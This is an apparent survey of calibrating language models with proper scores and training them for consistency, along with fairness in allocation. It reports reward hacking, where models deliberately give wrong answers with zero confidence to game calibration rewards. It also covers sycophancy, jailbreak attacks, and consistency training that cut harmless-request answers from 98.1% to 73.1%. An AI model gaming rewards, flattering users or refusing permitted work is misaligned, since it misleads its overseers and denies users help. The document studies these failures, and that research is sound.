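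The same idea can reveal how sure a forecaster is of a probability. Suppose one forecaster says 50% because the coin is fair, and another says 50% because the coin has either two heads or two tails and nobody knows which. We can distinguish these cases only by flipping the same coin at least twice, because two flips match half the time in the first case and always in the second.

### Models that can't state every true probability

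The argument for the Brier score assumes that the learner can reach the true probabilities, and real models often can't. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give an example in which logistic regression reaches its lowest possible loss and is still badly miscalibrated. Negative cases have a feature $x$ spread evenly from −3 to 1, positive cases from −1 to 3, and the two kinds are equally common. The true chance of a positive is then 0 below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, which gives about 79% at $x=0.9$, where the true chance is 50%. A constant prediction of 50% would be perfectly calibrated, but the smooth curve has a lower loss.

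Błasiok and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its stated probabilities would reduce its expected loss. If forecasts of 0.9 come true 70% of the time, replacing every 0.9 with 0.7 lowers the average Brier loss on those forecasts by 0.04. If every forecast already matches its success rate, no such replacement can lower the expected loss, because the loss is proper. A calibrated model can therefore still have a loss far from the lowest possible.

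They also prove an approximate version for gentle relabellings, in which the size of the correction can't change faster than the forecast itself. If no gentle relabelling lowers the squared loss by more than 0.0025, then a smoothed measure of calibration error is at most 0.05. This may explain why large neural networks are often calibrated. A few extra layers can perform a gentle relabelling, so a well-trained network has probably already made any such correction that would lower its loss. But the condition applies to the loss on new data, and a network that has memorised a small training set can be overconfident despite a very low training loss.

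Language models give some support to this explanation. In pretraining, they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) under the logarithmic loss, which is proper. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated on this measure when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration became unreliable after instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning, and when the models reasoned step by step before answering. The result for step-by-step reasoning fits the theory, because a model can correct its confidence in an answer only if it can predict that answer before it starts writing.

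### Training models to state their confidence

A developer can also put a proper score directly into the reward. In July 2025, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and a confidence $q$, a program checks whether the answer is correct, and the reward is

$$R = z - (q-z)^2,$$

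where $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Everything in this formula concerns one response.

They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. Training on correctness alone gave an accuracy of 63.0% and an ECE of 0.37, while RLCR gave an accuracy of 62.1% and an ECE of 0.03. On mathematics, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost no change in accuracy. Changing the prompt helped much less than changing the reward. When they asked the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34.

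The improvement carried over only partly to new kinds of questions. On six datasets not used in training, the HotpotQA model had an average ECE of 0.21, much better than 0.46 for correctness training and 0.40 for the untrained model. Its confidence still differed from its accuracy by 21 points on average.

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Before the model writes its confidence, it has a probability $w_i$ for each whole percentage $i$ from 0 to 100. The loss is the expected Brier score over all of them:

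$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} w_i\Big(z - \frac{i}{100}\Big)^2.$$

Li and colleagues prove that this loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage closest to its true chance of being right. They trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on that dataset and four others. Average ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for a Llama model and from 0.439 to 0.188 for a Ministral model, but only from 0.378 to 0.287 for a Qwen model. The Qwen model's ECE was still 0.42 on HotpotQA, the dataset it was trained on, so training may stop well short of the optimum even with a proper loss.

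### Confidence reward hacking

RLCR rewards correctness as well as calibration because a proper score alone has a perverse optimum. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states zero confidence has a perfect Brier score. Suppose the model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states $p$. The expected RLCR reward is then

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2,$$

which rises with $p$, so the model always does better by giving its best answer.

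The relative weight of the two terms matters. If the Brier term counts double, the expected reward is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a reward of zero, so it scores higher on average than an honest attempt at any question the model would probably get wrong.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (July 2026) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that models do exploit such rewards. The paper calls this confidence reward hacking. The table gives the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on a version of HotpotQA with some passages removed.

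| Reward | Expected reward at confidence $p$ | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | $p$ | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier | $p^2$ | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | $p(2p-1)$ | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Minus Brier only | $-p(1-p)$ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the Brier term doubled, accuracy fell by more than half on the hard questions and by about a sixth on the easy ones, as the formula predicts. Some models hacked the reward by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. However, the same reward barely affected accuracy on one mathematics dataset and reduced it to almost zero on another.

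Tan and colleagues also worked out which rewards based on correctness and stated confidence are safe in theory. Stating the true probability of being correct must earn the highest expected reward, and that expected reward must never fall as the probability rises. The logarithmic score fails the second condition, even with a correctness reward of 1, because it penalises a correct answer without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero. Below a confidence of about 27%, a wrong answer earns more than a correct one given with the same confidence. Reducing the weight of the logarithmic score and limiting stated confidence to a range slightly narrower than 0 to 1 solves the problem.

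### How training can undo a proper score

A proper score can also fail because of the algorithm that maximises it. GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this step makes models overconfident when the outcome is uncertain.

For example, suppose a project has a 70% chance of success, and the model drafts two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9. The table gives each forecast's reward (its negative Brier score) relative to the group's mean.

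| | Forecast of 0.7 | Forecast of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Project succeeds | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| Project fails | +0.16 | −0.16 |
| Average over outcomes | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Average after dividing by the standard deviation | −0.4 | +0.4 |

Without the division, the correct forecast wins. The standard deviation is 0.04 after a success and 0.16 after a failure, so dividing by it turns every difference into plus or minus 1. A failure then counts no more than a success, and the overconfident forecast wins because successes are more common.

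Bereket and Leskovec trained a language model to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, with the same logarithmic score as the reward in every run. Expected calibration error was 0.29 with standard GRPO, which divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and 0.04 without that division. Two other algorithms that don't divide did equally well. The division makes the effective reward depend on the policy's other forecasts, so training no longer maximises a fixed score.

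Models may also fail to try enough different confidence levels. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo et al., 2026) examined three models that, before calibration training, stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence levels that a model samples, and the update to each level is proportional to its current probability. Training one of these models with RLCR lowered ECE but did not raise AUC, so the model's confidence was no better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. The model had mostly shifted between a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two mathematics benchmarks, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

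This is close to the policy that always gives a confidence of 0.7, which is well calibrated but doesn't help decide which answers to trust. RLCR doesn't always produce such a policy. Damani and colleagues measured an AUC on HotpotQA of 0.69 with RLCR and 0.50 with correctness training. The outcome may depend on the starting model. Wang and colleagues found that first fine-tuning a model on examples spread evenly over the confidence scale improved ECE and AUC under five reinforcement-learning methods.

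A more radical remedy is to stop sampling the confidence as text. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and uses the model's relative probability for the high-confidence token as its confidence. This number can take any value between 0 and 1, and ordinary gradient descent can adjust it directly. The paper reports better accuracy and calibration in mathematics and programming than with methods that sample a written number.

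### Confidence from agreement between samples

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, sample several answers to a question and treat the model as confident if the answers mostly mean the same thing, instead of asking it to state its confidence. Their method, CSR, rewards each correct answer for agreeing with the other samples and each wrong answer for disagreeing with them, in addition to rewarding correctness. An answer's reward therefore depends on the other samples, unlike a proper score for a stated probability.

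The table gives averages over four question-answering datasets, with ECE first and AUC second.

| Model | Before training | RLCR | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 / 0.747 | 0.163 / 0.702 | 0.108 / 0.834 |
| Qwen | 0.259 / 0.788 | 0.199 / 0.703 | 0.111 / 0.868 |
| Mistral | 0.201 / 0.743 | 0.184 / 0.675 | 0.130 / 0.805 |

Part of this advantage comes from how each method measures confidence. The RLCR figures use the confidence number the model writes, while the other two columns use agreement between samples. Even the untrained models have a higher AUC with sample agreement than RLCR has with its written number. The improvement from the untrained models to CSR is a fairer test of the training, and it is substantial for all three models.

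The agreement reward isn't a proper score, because it is highest when all correct answers agree and every wrong answer is different, whatever the true probability of being right. Its good calibration is an experimental finding, without a guarantee like the Brier score's. The agreement term also gives no direct incentive to find correct answers, so Yu and colleagues combine it with the correctness reward and increase its weight during training.

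### Calibrating the judge

A developer can calibrate the model that gives the reward instead of the model that receives it. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (November 2026), Agnihotri and Kapoor used a judge from their company, FuturixAI, that gives the probability that an answer is correct without seeing the answer key. They adjusted its probabilities with two parameters, fitted to 1,024 labelled responses by maximum likelihood. That is the same as minimising the logarithmic score, so the calibration again came from per-example feedback with known outcomes.

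A small Qwen model trained on these probabilities improved from 72.2% to 76.8% on MATH500, a standard set of math problems. Training on the answer key gave 76.9%, while random rewards added only 0.65 points. On the responses that the policy wrote during training, the judge had an ECE of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge built on the same underlying model that read its probabilities from ordinary next-token predictions.

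These results show that a calibrated judge can replace an answer key on such problems, but not that its better calibration caused the gain. They only partly supported the prediction that the calibrated judge would train a better policy than the other judge. Its calibration also depended on the mix of problems. On problems that the policy mostly failed, it gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were.

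### Why approval can't replace the outcome

A proper score requires the outcome, which a grant-making foundation may not learn for years. Asking readers whether a stated chance seems reasonable would be quicker, but it works only if their opinions are accurate, because readers who don't know the outcome can only compare the stated chance with their own opinion. If readers believe that a type of project succeeds 90% of the time and the true figure is 60%, rewarding their approval teaches the model to say 90%.

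Readers may also like confidence for its own sake. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters penalise answers that admit uncertainty, and that preference training therefore rewards confident assertion. The paper reports no experiments of its own.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence of such a bias in reward models. The study added a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to each response from a standard test set. Between two copies of the same response, the reward models consistently preferred the one with the high score, even if people had rejected the response. Ordinary preference data rarely include stated confidence, so the reward models had little chance to learn what the scores should mean. Models trained against such rewards generally became more accurate but less well calibrated.

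Raters aren't the only source of overconfidence. A reward for correctness alone involves no human approval, yet it generally produced the most overconfident models in Tan and colleagues' experiments. A correct answer earns the same reward at any stated confidence, so the reward does nothing to reduce overconfidence that a model already has.

Leng and colleagues tried two repairs that don't need outcomes. One trains the reward model to prefer high confidence on responses that people chose and low confidence on those they rejected. On a set of school mathematics problems, this reduced a Llama model's ECE by 6.4 percentage points compared with standard training. The other compares a response's reward-model score $\hat r$, computed without the confidence statement, with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores. With stated confidence $s$ between 0 and 1, the adjusted reward is

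$$\hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

Both repairs made overconfident models better calibrated, but neither gives the highest reward for stating the true probability. The second reward is linear in $s$, so it is highest at $s=1$ when a response scores above average and at $s=0$ when it scores below average. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% is never the single best choice under this reward.

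## Consistency across cases

A perfectly calibrated model can still fund one of two nearly identical applications and decline the other. Whether judgments of single applications can prevent this depends on what the foundation means by consistency. If every application has a right decision, judges who recognise it will also teach the model to be consistent. But if two rules are equally acceptable and the model only has to keep to one of them, no fixed score for single decisions can express that goal.

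### Three kinds of consistency

The simplest consistency requirement is that rewording a case shouldn't change the answer. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training language models to be self-consistent, writes such requirements as $f(g(x)) = f(x)$ for every $x$. Here $g$ is a change that shouldn't matter, such as a paraphrase or a remark about which answer the user would prefer. A model that changes its answer to match such a remark is sycophantic, so the paper treats sycophancy as a failure of consistency.

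A broader demand is that similar people should receive similar treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012) gave this idea, now called individual fairness, a precise form in *Fairness Through Awareness*:

$$D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x),\, \pi(\cdot \mid x')\big) \le d(x,x').$$

The right-hand side measures how different two applicants are in the respects that matter, and someone has to supply that measure. The left-hand side measures how differently the policy treats them. When the only decisions are "fund" and "decline", this second measure can be the difference in their chances of a grant. Unlike a condition on group averages, this condition applies to every pair of applicants.

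Suppose merit ranges evenly from 0 to 1, a grant is worth the applicant's merit minus 0.5, and a difference of 0.01 in merit may change the chance of a grant by at most five percentage points. A cut-off at 0.5 breaks this rule, because an applicant at 0.499 has no chance and one at 0.501 is certain of a grant. The best policy that follows the rule raises the chance steadily from zero at a merit of 0.4 to 100% at 0.6, and loses about 1% of the cut-off's total value.

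A KL penalty can produce this kind of gradual change. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the reward model's score for "fund" minus its score for "decline". If the reference model funds half of all applications at random, the best policy funds $x$ with probability $\sigma(\Delta(x)/\beta)$. The slope of $\sigma$ never exceeds one quarter, so two applicants' chances differ by at most

$$\frac{|\Delta(x)-\Delta(x')|}{4\beta}.$$

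If the reward model gives similar applicants similar gaps, the policy will treat them similarly. The guarantee weakens as $\beta$ shrinks, and it fails if the reward model scores similar cases very differently.

Keeping to a convention is a different requirement. If some applications arrive a few hours after the deadline, the foundation could defensibly admit all of them or reject all of them, but it would be unfair to admit some and reject others. Individual fairness doesn't rule out this unequal treatment, because it compares probabilities rather than outcomes. A policy that tosses a separate coin for each late application gives every late applicant the same 50% chance, yet any two of them get different decisions half the time.

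### Two late applications

Two late applications are enough to show why scores for single decisions can't teach "either rule, but always the same one". Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the scores for decisions on the first and second application, with $A$ for admit and $R$ for reject. Write $V(AR)$ for the total score of the policy that admits the first and rejects the second, and so on. Then

$$V(AR) + V(RA) = V(AA) + V(RR),$$

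because each side adds up the same four numbers, $s_1(A)$, $s_1(R)$, $s_2(A)$ and $s_2(R)$.

Suppose both consistent policies, $AA$ and $RR$, reach the highest possible total, $M$. The two inconsistent policies then total $2M$ between them. Neither can exceed $M$, so both equal $M$, and all four policies tie. If one application is more common than the other, its scores count for more, and the argument still works.

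Even if we let one consistent policy score higher than the other, the higher-scoring inconsistent policy always scores at least as much as the lower-scoring consistent one. For example, a reward of one point for each admission gives $AA$ two points, the inconsistent policies one point each, and $RR$ zero. This reward trains the model to admit late applications, but it also ranks inconsistent treatment above consistent rejection.

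The problem grows with the number of cases. With ten late applications, there are 1,024 deterministic policies, only two of which are consistent. If fixed scores make both consistent policies optimal, each application's two decisions must have equal scores, which makes all 1,024 policies optimal.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* proves the same result with a mirror-image example. An agent has the same two actions available in each of two states and must choose a different action in each. This resembles XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Swapping the names of the actions in one state turns "choose differently" into "choose the same", so a reward that could express one goal could express the other. The same limit applies to the goal of always moving in the same direction on a grid. No reward based only on the agent's position and move ranks all four acceptable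 policies above every other policy.

The paper also tested how common such goals are. For each setting, it drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in a small environment, usually with four states and three actions, and checked whether any reward could express each set. In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no reward could express. The share of sets that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. Two opposite conventions are an extreme case, since they disagree about every application.

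For separate cases with two possible decisions each, a direct count gives the exact shares. In the table, the strict standard requires all the acceptable policies, and no others, to be optimal. The looser standard requires only that every acceptable policy outscore every unacceptable one.

| Cases | Possible sets of acceptable policies | Expressible, strict standard | Expressible, looser standard |
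|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 9 (60%) | 13 (87%) |
| 3 | 255 | 27 (11%) | 103 (40%) |
| 4 | 65,535 | 81 (0.1%) | 1,881 (3%) |

With two cases, the only sets that fail the looser standard are "the same decision on both" and "different decisions". Most of the sets in the lower rows are arbitrary collections that nobody would want, so the small percentages don't mean that rewards fail for most practical goals. But people do want consistency, and it is among the first goals to fail.

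### Correct answers and agreed conventions

The proof assumes that both decisions are acceptable. If each case has one correct answer, and equivalent cases have the same one, judges who see one case at a time can teach consistency by rewarding correct answers.

A mostly correct policy may still be quite inconsistent. When two equivalent applications get different decisions, exactly one is wrong, so the share of mismatched pairs can't exceed twice the error rate. Within that limit, the share depends on how the errors fall across pairs. With an error rate of 10%, it is 18% if the errors are independent and zero if every mistake on one member of a pair is repeated on the other.

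Where there is no correct answer, someone can create one by fixing the convention in advance. Once the guidelines say that the foundation admits applications up to 24 hours late, a judge can check each decision against them. It is then possible to apply Skalse and Abate's construction, which rewards one chosen policy and penalises every departure from it. The foundation could even choose the convention by coin toss, as long as it tosses the coin once and writes the result into every prompt.

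Raters who work separately can't settle on a shared rule. Each may be consistent, but a rater who sees one late application and two draft decisions can't tell which rule the others follow. Nothing in their task makes them agree, though they may happen to if one option seems more natural.

Suppose 60% of raters always admit late applications and 40% always reject them. A reward model trained on their comparisons learns to score "admit" 0.41 points above "reject", the gap at which Bradley–Terry predicts a 60% preference. It would learn the same gap if every rater admitted 60% of late applications at random, so we can't tell from the gap whether each rater was consistent.

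How this gap affects the policy depends on the KL penalty. With a reference model that admits half of late applications and a penalty weight of 1, the best policy admits 60% of them at random, so two late applicants get the same decision only 52% of the time. With a weight of 0.1, the policy admits 98% and treats two applicants alike 97% of the time. Strong optimisation can thus turn a slim majority into a nearly uniform practice, even without a reward for consistency.

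This works only if the same side has the majority everywhere. Suppose most raters who read science applications admit late ones, while most who read arts applications reject them. The reward model can distinguish the subjects, so it learns both preferences, and strong optimisation produces a policy that admits every late science application and rejects every late arts application. Each rater followed a reasonable rule, but the result is the unequal treatment the foundation wanted to avoid. A developer who records which rater made each judgment can look for such patterns and choose one rule for everyone.

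### Inconsistent reward models

Reward models also introduce their own inconsistencies. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presented an early test, a benchmark called Contrast Instructions. It pairs similar-looking instructions that need different responses, such as questions about the primary colours in additive and subtractive colour models. A reward model should score each response higher with its own instruction than with the other.

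Reward models built on the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA did little better than guessing. They picked the right one of two responses to an instruction 53.6% of the time, and the right one of two instructions for a response 49.4% of the time. The majority vote of three of the researchers on 100 examples was right about 82% of the time on both tasks. The failure on instructions fits the theory, because choosing between instructions requires comparing scores across prompts, and the standard loss doesn't determine the constant added to each prompt's scores.

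Training on examples in the same format raised the two figures to 64.2% and 62.9%, while accuracy on ordinary comparisons rose only from 75.6% to 76.6%. A standard accuracy test would therefore have missed most of the change. In a separate experiment on Stack Exchange questions, human raters scored a policy trained with the more consistent reward model at 57.8% for usefulness, compared with 50.9% for one trained with the standard model.

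Contrast Instructions checks whether scores change when the meaning changes, while *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests whether preferences stay the same when the text changes but its meaning doesn't. It applies 28 kinds of transformation, including paraphrases, typing errors and changes of layout, to a standard benchmark on which some leading reward models scored 95% or more. In the benchmark's mathematics questions, the correct answers always appeared in one format and the wrong answers in another. Swapping the two formats reduced one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, which suggests that the model had partly learned to recognise the format.

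To reduce this sensitivity, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on human ratings $s$ and on automatic paraphrases $\tilde y$ of each response, with the loss

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2.$$

The second term compares two scores. A reward model that gave every response the same score would make this term zero, so the human ratings in the first term are essential. On chat questions, the transformations reduced a standard model's accuracy by 15.3 points and the new model's by only 7.9. The improvement extended to transformations that were not paraphrases. Accuracy on the original chat questions fell from 93.6% to 90.5%, but an AI judge preferred the outputs produced with the new model in up to 59% of comparisons.

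Newer general-purpose models have the same weakness when they act as reward models. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) showed models recordings of robots and asked them to rate progress towards a goal from 1 to 5, rewording the goal while keeping the recording the same. The benchmark has 2,390 recordings and 21,673 paraphrases. Three AI models, two of which were also tested, checked the paraphrases for changes in meaning. The table gives the share of recordings that received both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5) under different wordings.

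| Model | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Action described as a goal, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 14% | 16% |
| RoboReward-4B | 3% | 7% | 9% |

These figures count a recording if any two of its roughly nine wordings produce conflicting verdicts, so a single paraphrase changes the verdict less often. For GPT-5.1 in the last column, a single paraphrase changed the verdict 10% of the time. The most stable model, RoboReward-4B, was also one of the smallest, but its developers had trained it specifically to score robot recordings. Larger general models were not always more stable. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 was less stable than the 12-billion one on all three kinds of paraphrase. Jeung and colleagues also found that, among models with similar average errors, the less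 stable ones chose worse recordings when asked to pick the best of several.

AI judges of text are also inconsistent. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges rated translated and paraphrased versions of the same response differently, which could let a harmful response pass after rewording. According to *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), earlier research found that judges' relative preferences are often consistent when their absolute ratings are not. This is a problem for developers who want to use absolute ratings to make scores comparable across prompts.

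### Training on pairs of prompts

A developer can also train the policy itself on pairs of related cases. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) did this at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Each pair consists of a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question, and a wrapped prompt, which is the same prompt with something irrelevant added, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer. The model first answers the clean prompt. Training then makes it more likely to give that answer to the wrapped prompt. Chua and colleagues introduced this method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), in earlier work.

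The team's own variant, activation consistency training (ACT), trains the model's internal state instead of its answer. It minimises the squared distance between the model's activations (the numbers a network computes as it reads) on the clean and wrapped prompts. The table gives the share of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong answer, then its accuracy on the same questions without any suggestion.

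| Training | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% / 81.4% | 86.0% / 90.3% |
| BCT | 79.5% / 82.3% | 89.2% / 89.1% |
| ACT | 80.1% / 83.3% | 86.7% / 87.8% |
| Preference pairs | 72.5% / 82.9% | 73.0% / 89.6% |
| Answers from an older model | 73.0% / 79.7% | 81.4% / 66.4% |

Both methods helped Gemma considerably. Gemini, which was less sycophantic to begin with, improved by about three points with BCT and hardly at all with ACT. The "preference pairs" row shows results for direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In each pair, the preferred response was the model's answer to the clean prompt, and the rejected one was its answer to the wrapped prompt. Training on these pairs made Gemini more sycophantic, and the paper doesn't explain why.

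The two-case proof still applies to BCT, which fixes a convention in advance by using the model's own answer to the clean prompt as the target. The team generated these answers before training and kept them fixed, so each wrapped prompt had a definite target and the loss was an ordinary average over single examples. The comparison between cases took place when the team built the dataset. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) keeps the asymmetry between clean and wrapped prompts. Its teacher sees the clean question, while its student also sees the user's wrong suggestion.

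### Political even-handedness

Sometimes neither prompt in a pair is the clean one, and neither response serves as the standard for the other. If one user asks for an essay in favour of a policy and another asks for an essay against it, a developer may want both users to get equally good help. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a short list of points for the other may each be fine responses, but together they are evidence of bias.

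Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an evaluation built on such pairs. It has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mainly from American politics, and covers nine types of task, including essays, stories and jokes. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads both responses and compares their depth, engagement and strength of evidence. For even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The top four scores are too close to rank with confidence, and the models ran under different settings, some with a system prompt and some without.

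Using one of the tested models as the grader invites suspicion, so Anthropic repeated part of the test with other graders. On individual pairs, GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar exercise. The two models differed most over Llama 4. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, however, and Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

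The training Anthropic describes uses single responses, and reinforcement learning rewards Claude for those that fit written traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. The traits work like a convention fixed in advance, since a judge can check one response against them. But they can't specify how long or enthusiastic an essay should be to match an essay for the other side that the judge hasn't seen.

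*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses the pairs in training. One reward encourages the same tone towards both sides, and another encourages equal helpfulness. A model trained only for equal tone learns to hedge and refuse everywhere, while one trained only for equal helpfulness uncritically adopts whatever position the user requests and keeps its subtler biases. Training on both rewards prevents both problems.

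### Consistently wrong answers

Those shortcuts point to a general objection to rewarding consistency: a model can earn just as high a reward when all its answers are wrong. A model that reviews grant applications would treat like cases perfectly alike if it rejected everyone, or if it marked down every applicant with a foreign degree.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, show that this is a practical problem. They fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave, which gave 108 test models. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training, most of which used the model's own outputs as training targets. The effect depended on the misbehaviour. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, fell in 80% of runs with the two methods that worked best against it. But sycophancy usually got worse, falling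 in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

Their theory explains how this can happen when a method generates several answers and trains on the highest-scoring one, such as the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are bad and the method picks the highest-scoring of three. If bad answers always score higher than good ones, the method picks a bad answer whenever at least one of the three is bad, which is 66% of the time. If bad answers always score lower, it picks one only when all three are bad, which is 3% of the time. Training on the selected answers therefore reinforces whichever kind scores higher. Selection was only part of the explanation, though, because fine-tuning on the models' own outputs without selection accounted for much of the fall in the less stable kinds of misbehaviour.

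The seven methods included BCT and ACT, which had reduced sycophancy at Google DeepMind. The starting models may explain the difference in results. Africa and Mani had made theirs sycophantic by training them to confirm users' correct arithmetic answers, after which the models confirmed wrong answers too. The DeepMind team used ordinary models that usually answered well when nobody suggested an answer. Irpan and colleagues state that their method assumes good behaviour on clean prompts and could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. When they worked on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, they therefore used only those harmful requests that the model already refused when asked plainly.

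Even with good targets, a model can learn to ignore too much. BCT cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test, but it also cut the share of harmless requests the model answered from 98.1% to 73.1% on a set written to resemble jailbreaks. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) similarly reports that the training makes models follow cues in a prompt less often without teaching them which cues to follow. For example, a model should ignore a user's guess when answering a factual question but change its answer when the user corrects a misread budget.

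Consistency and correctness need separate tests. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports that two small AI judges repeated their own ratings exactly 97.3% and 92.3% of the time, and contrasts this with their agreement with human raters. A developer who tests only for repeatability would miss any mistake that a judge makes every time.

Training for consistency can also make mistakes harder to find. Suppose a grant model is right about 90% of applications, with independent errors. The foundation then makes it reuse its decision on the first of two equivalent applications for the second. Accuracy stays at 90% and mismatches fall from 18% of pairs to none, but the share of pairs in which both decisions are wrong rises from 1% to 10%. Before the change, the foundation knew from any mismatch that one of the two decisions was wrong, though not which one. Now it can find errors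 only by checking decisions against correct answers.

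## Proportional allocation

A foundation with one grant left and two equally strong applicants can fund only one, so it can't treat them alike. It can still be fair over many such ties between a northern and a southern region by funding each region about half the time. A model can meet this target by choosing at random in each case or by keeping count across cases. A fixed reward alone can't make random choice the only best policy. Adding a KL penalty can, but whoever sets the reward then has to know both the target share and how often the reference model picks each region.

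### Average shares and exact quotas

Suppose 100 ties arise in a year, each between a northern and a southern applicant. If the model picks every winner with an independent even chance, the North wins 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. It wins exactly 50 only 8% of the time, and about 3.5% of the time it wins fewer than 40 or more than 60. With 10,000 ties, the standard deviation is 50 wins, or 0.5% of the total. With four ties, there is a one in eight chance that one region wins all four grants.

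If the foundation wants each applicant in a tie to have an even chance, independent draws are right, whatever the final count. But they can't guarantee a quota, such as 50 grants for each region.

Shuffling 50 slips marked "North" and 50 marked "South", then using one for each tie, gives every applicant an even chance in advance and makes the final count exact. Strict alternation between regions also meets the quota, but it is worse because anyone who knows the order can predict the winner. The model can get the same result as shuffling by picking the northern applicant in each tie with probability $a/n$, where $a$ is the number of wins the North has left and $n$ is the number of ties remaining. With ten wins left and 12 ties to go, that probability is 83%.

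The model needs those two numbers in its prompt. Without them, if it cannot distinguish one tie from another, it can best approximate the quota by making an independent random choice for each tie.

### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued for utilitarianism from the axioms of expected utility, under which a gamble is worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, his theorem implies that moral evaluation must track the sum of individuals' utilities.

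Suppose Ann and Ben have equal claims to a kidney that only one of them can have, and giving it to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Ben. Under expected utility, tossing a coin for the kidney is then exactly as good as handing it to Ann, because averaging two equal values gives the same value. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is better, because it gives Ben a fair chance.

Anyone who agrees with Diamond values a mixture of two outcomes above either outcome alone, which no linear objective allows. A judge who scores outcomes one by one will miss the mixture's advantage, because "Ann gets it" and "Ben gets it" deserve the same score, and neither outcome shows what chance the other person had.

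Harsanyi replied in 1975 that a society should be at least as rational as its members, so the same axioms apply to it. Another possible reply is that Diamond's outcomes omit how the choice was made. "Ben misses out after a fair draw" is arguably a better outcome than "Ben misses out because someone chose Ann". If the outcomes include this difference, expected utility can favour the lottery.

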